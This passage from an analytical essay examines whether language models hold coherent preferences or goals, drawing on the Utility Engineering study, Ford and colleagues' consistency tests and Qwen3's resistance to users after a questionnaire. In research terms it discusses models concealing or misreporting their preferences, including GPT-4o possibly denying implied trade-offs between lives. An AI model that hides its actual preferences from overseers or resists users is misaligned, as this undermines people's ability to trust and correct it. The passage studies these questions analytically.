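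Schwitzgebel describes a manager, Alfred, who owes part of his career to an older colleague. Alfred is disposed to react gratefully if the colleague turns up looking rumpled and insecure, but ungratefully if the colleague looks sleek and confident. Someone who knew both conditions could predict Alfred's reactions quite well, although "grateful" would be a poor description of him.

Some of the instability in models may come from dispositions that appear only under certain conditions. Qwen3 235B, for example, mostly resisted users only after a questionnaire about independent judgement. If that pattern repeats in new tests, it is a dependable disposition with a known trigger.

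An if–then pattern doesn't by itself show a goal. The concealing agent buys from the cheaper supplier if that supplier is Northgate and from the more expensive one otherwise, and a single goal explains why its choices change when they do. If the erratic agent bought cheap paper whenever a request contained the word "budget", that pattern would be just as reliable, but no goal would explain it. Researchers who find a trigger still have to ask what the change achieves. For Qwen, the questionnaire may simply have worked as a suggestion.

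### Do models' choices form coherent preferences?

Researchers can look for goals by studying a model's choices, without relying on what it says about its character. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested 23 models on 500 possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. A model saw two outcomes at a time and had to answer "A" or "B" to say which state of the world it would prefer. They presented each pair in both orders and combined the answers, so a model that always answered "A" would count as indifferent.

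They then tried to place all the outcomes on one scale. Each outcome *x* has an average utility *μ*(*x*), a measure of how much the model values it, and a variance *σ*²(*x*), which allows for inconsistent answers. The probability that the model prefers *x* to *y* is

*P*(*x* ≻ *y*) = Φ( [*μ*(*x*) − *μ*(*y*)] / √[*σ*²(*x*) + *σ*²(*y*)] )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns the difference into a probability. Suppose the bottom line is 1. If a parrot is one unit above a goldfish, the model should choose the parrot 84% of the time. If the goldfish is one unit above a stick insect, the model should choose the parrot over the stick insect 98% of the time. A good fit therefore means that the model's answers about some pairs predict its answers about others.

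The fit improved as models became larger. The models also rarely had circular preferences, such as preferring a parrot to a goldfish, the goldfish to a stick insect, and the stick insect to the parrot. Random choices would be circular for 25% of sets of three options, while the rate for the largest models was below 1%.

#### Valuing the means to an end

Mazeika and colleagues also tested whether models value some states because of what they lead to. They wrote 20 scenarios, each with two starting states and two endings. One starting state might lead to the good ending 70% of the time and the other only 20%. If a model values the starting states only for what they lead to, their utilities should lie 70% and 20% of the way from the bad ending's utility to the good ending's. Larger models came closer to this pattern, which disappeared when the researchers used unrealistic probabilities.

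Another test used open-ended questions, such as which painting the model would save from a fire in a particular museum. The largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60% of the time. The researchers conclude that models increasingly use their utilities to guide decisions.

These findings make it implausible that large models' answers are a random collection. They may also include a real case of an agent that is mistaken about its preferences or conceals them. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, but Mazeika and colleagues say that it may deny such preferences when asked directly. If so, a model can misreport its preferences even when its choices are orderly, contrary to the second premise of the argument from failed prediction.

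However, orderly answers don't show that a model pursues anything. Its "choices" are mostly stated preferences that have no consequences. Rating a state highly because it leads to a good outcome is part of means–end reasoning, but it doesn't show that the model would find another way to reach that outcome if the usual one were blocked. A model could also produce an orderly ranking by predicting what people generally prefer. Larger models' rankings were more alike, which Mazeika and colleagues suspect is due to overlapping training data. People also absorb values from others, so a preference learned this way can be real, but a separate test is needed to show whether it guides the model's behavior.

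One of their own results suggests that a coherent ranking may not lead to consistent behavior over time. GPT-4o's choices between $1,000 now and a larger sum later closely fitted a hyperbolic curve, where an amount *A* received after a delay of *D* months is worth *A*/(1 + *kD*) today. With an illustrative *k* of 1, $1,500 in 13 months is worth $107 today and $1,000 in 12 months is worth $77, so the agent plans to wait for the larger sum. A year later, the $1,000 is available immediately and worth its full amount, while the $1,500 is a month away and worth only $750, so an agent that kept applying this curve would abandon its plan. People discount the future in a similar way and still have goals, but they often fail to follow through on them.

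#### When the form of the question changes

Mazeika and colleagues' main test always requires the model to choose, and Mahajan and colleagues' results suggest that this matters when a model has no firm preference. Forced answers can still be informative, since an indifferent model would split its choices evenly, but they don't show what a model would do if it could decline to choose.

The size of a preference is less certain than its direction. To calculate how many lives in one country equal one life in another, the researchers fit the curve

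*U*(*N*) = *a* ln *N* + *b*

where *N* is the number of lives, and *a* and *b* can differ between countries. If *a* is the same for two countries, the exchange rate is *e* raised to the power of the difference in *b* divided by *a*. A model that pays little attention to the number of lives has a small *a*, which turns a slight preference into an extreme rate. If *a* is 0.1, a difference of only 0.23 gives a rate of ten to one. On the scale in the parrot example, that difference means choosing one country over the other 59% of the time. A rate of ten to one can therefore come from a strong preference or from near-indifference to numbers.

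Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, tested whether the size of a preference survives a change of question. Six models read a description of what someone wanted in a flight, an apartment or a hotel. One question asked for the most that this person would pay for an item. Another described two items with listed prices and asked how much the second price would have to change to make the person indifferent between them. If one set of values *U* lies behind both answers, the change should be

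[*U*(*y*) − *q*] − [*U*(*x*) − *p*]

where *p* is the price of the first item, *x*, and *q* is the price of the second, *y*. Suppose a model says that someone would pay $400 for a flight listed at $300, and $500 for a flight listed at $350. The second flight is then the better deal by $50, so its price could rise by $50. If the model answers $120 when asked directly, no single set of values fits both answers.

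The researchers asked each question repeatedly and compared averages, which separates lasting disagreement from chance variation. They found large, persistent inconsistencies, particularly between the two kinds of question. They conclude that a single utility function can't faithfully summarise such judgements.

This doesn't refute Mazeika and colleagues' finding about order. A model can rank flights in a consistent order and still give dollar amounts that conflict. The models Ford and colleagues tested were also judging what another person would pay, so they could have been inconsistent about that person while having steady preferences of their own. Ford and colleagues' result bears more directly on exchange rates between lives, which depend on how strong preferences are. Until researchers obtain similar rates with another kind of question, those rates are better treated as results of the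 method than as trade-offs the model would act on.

There is similar evidence about cultural values. *The Personality Illusion* cites Khan and colleagues (2025) as showing that models' apparent alignment with particular cultures is unstable and depends on formatting. Goal-driven consistency requires a preference to persist even when the situation changes or the usual means of satisfying it are blocked. A preference that changes with the layout of a question fails an easier test than either of these.

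A harder test would start with a preference that the model shows across several kinds of question. Researchers would then give the model tools and a task that affects the preferred outcome, without mentioning that outcome, and block the easiest way to reach it. If the model found another way without being told to, and did so again under new wording and in a different task, its preference ranking would describe a goal it pursues.
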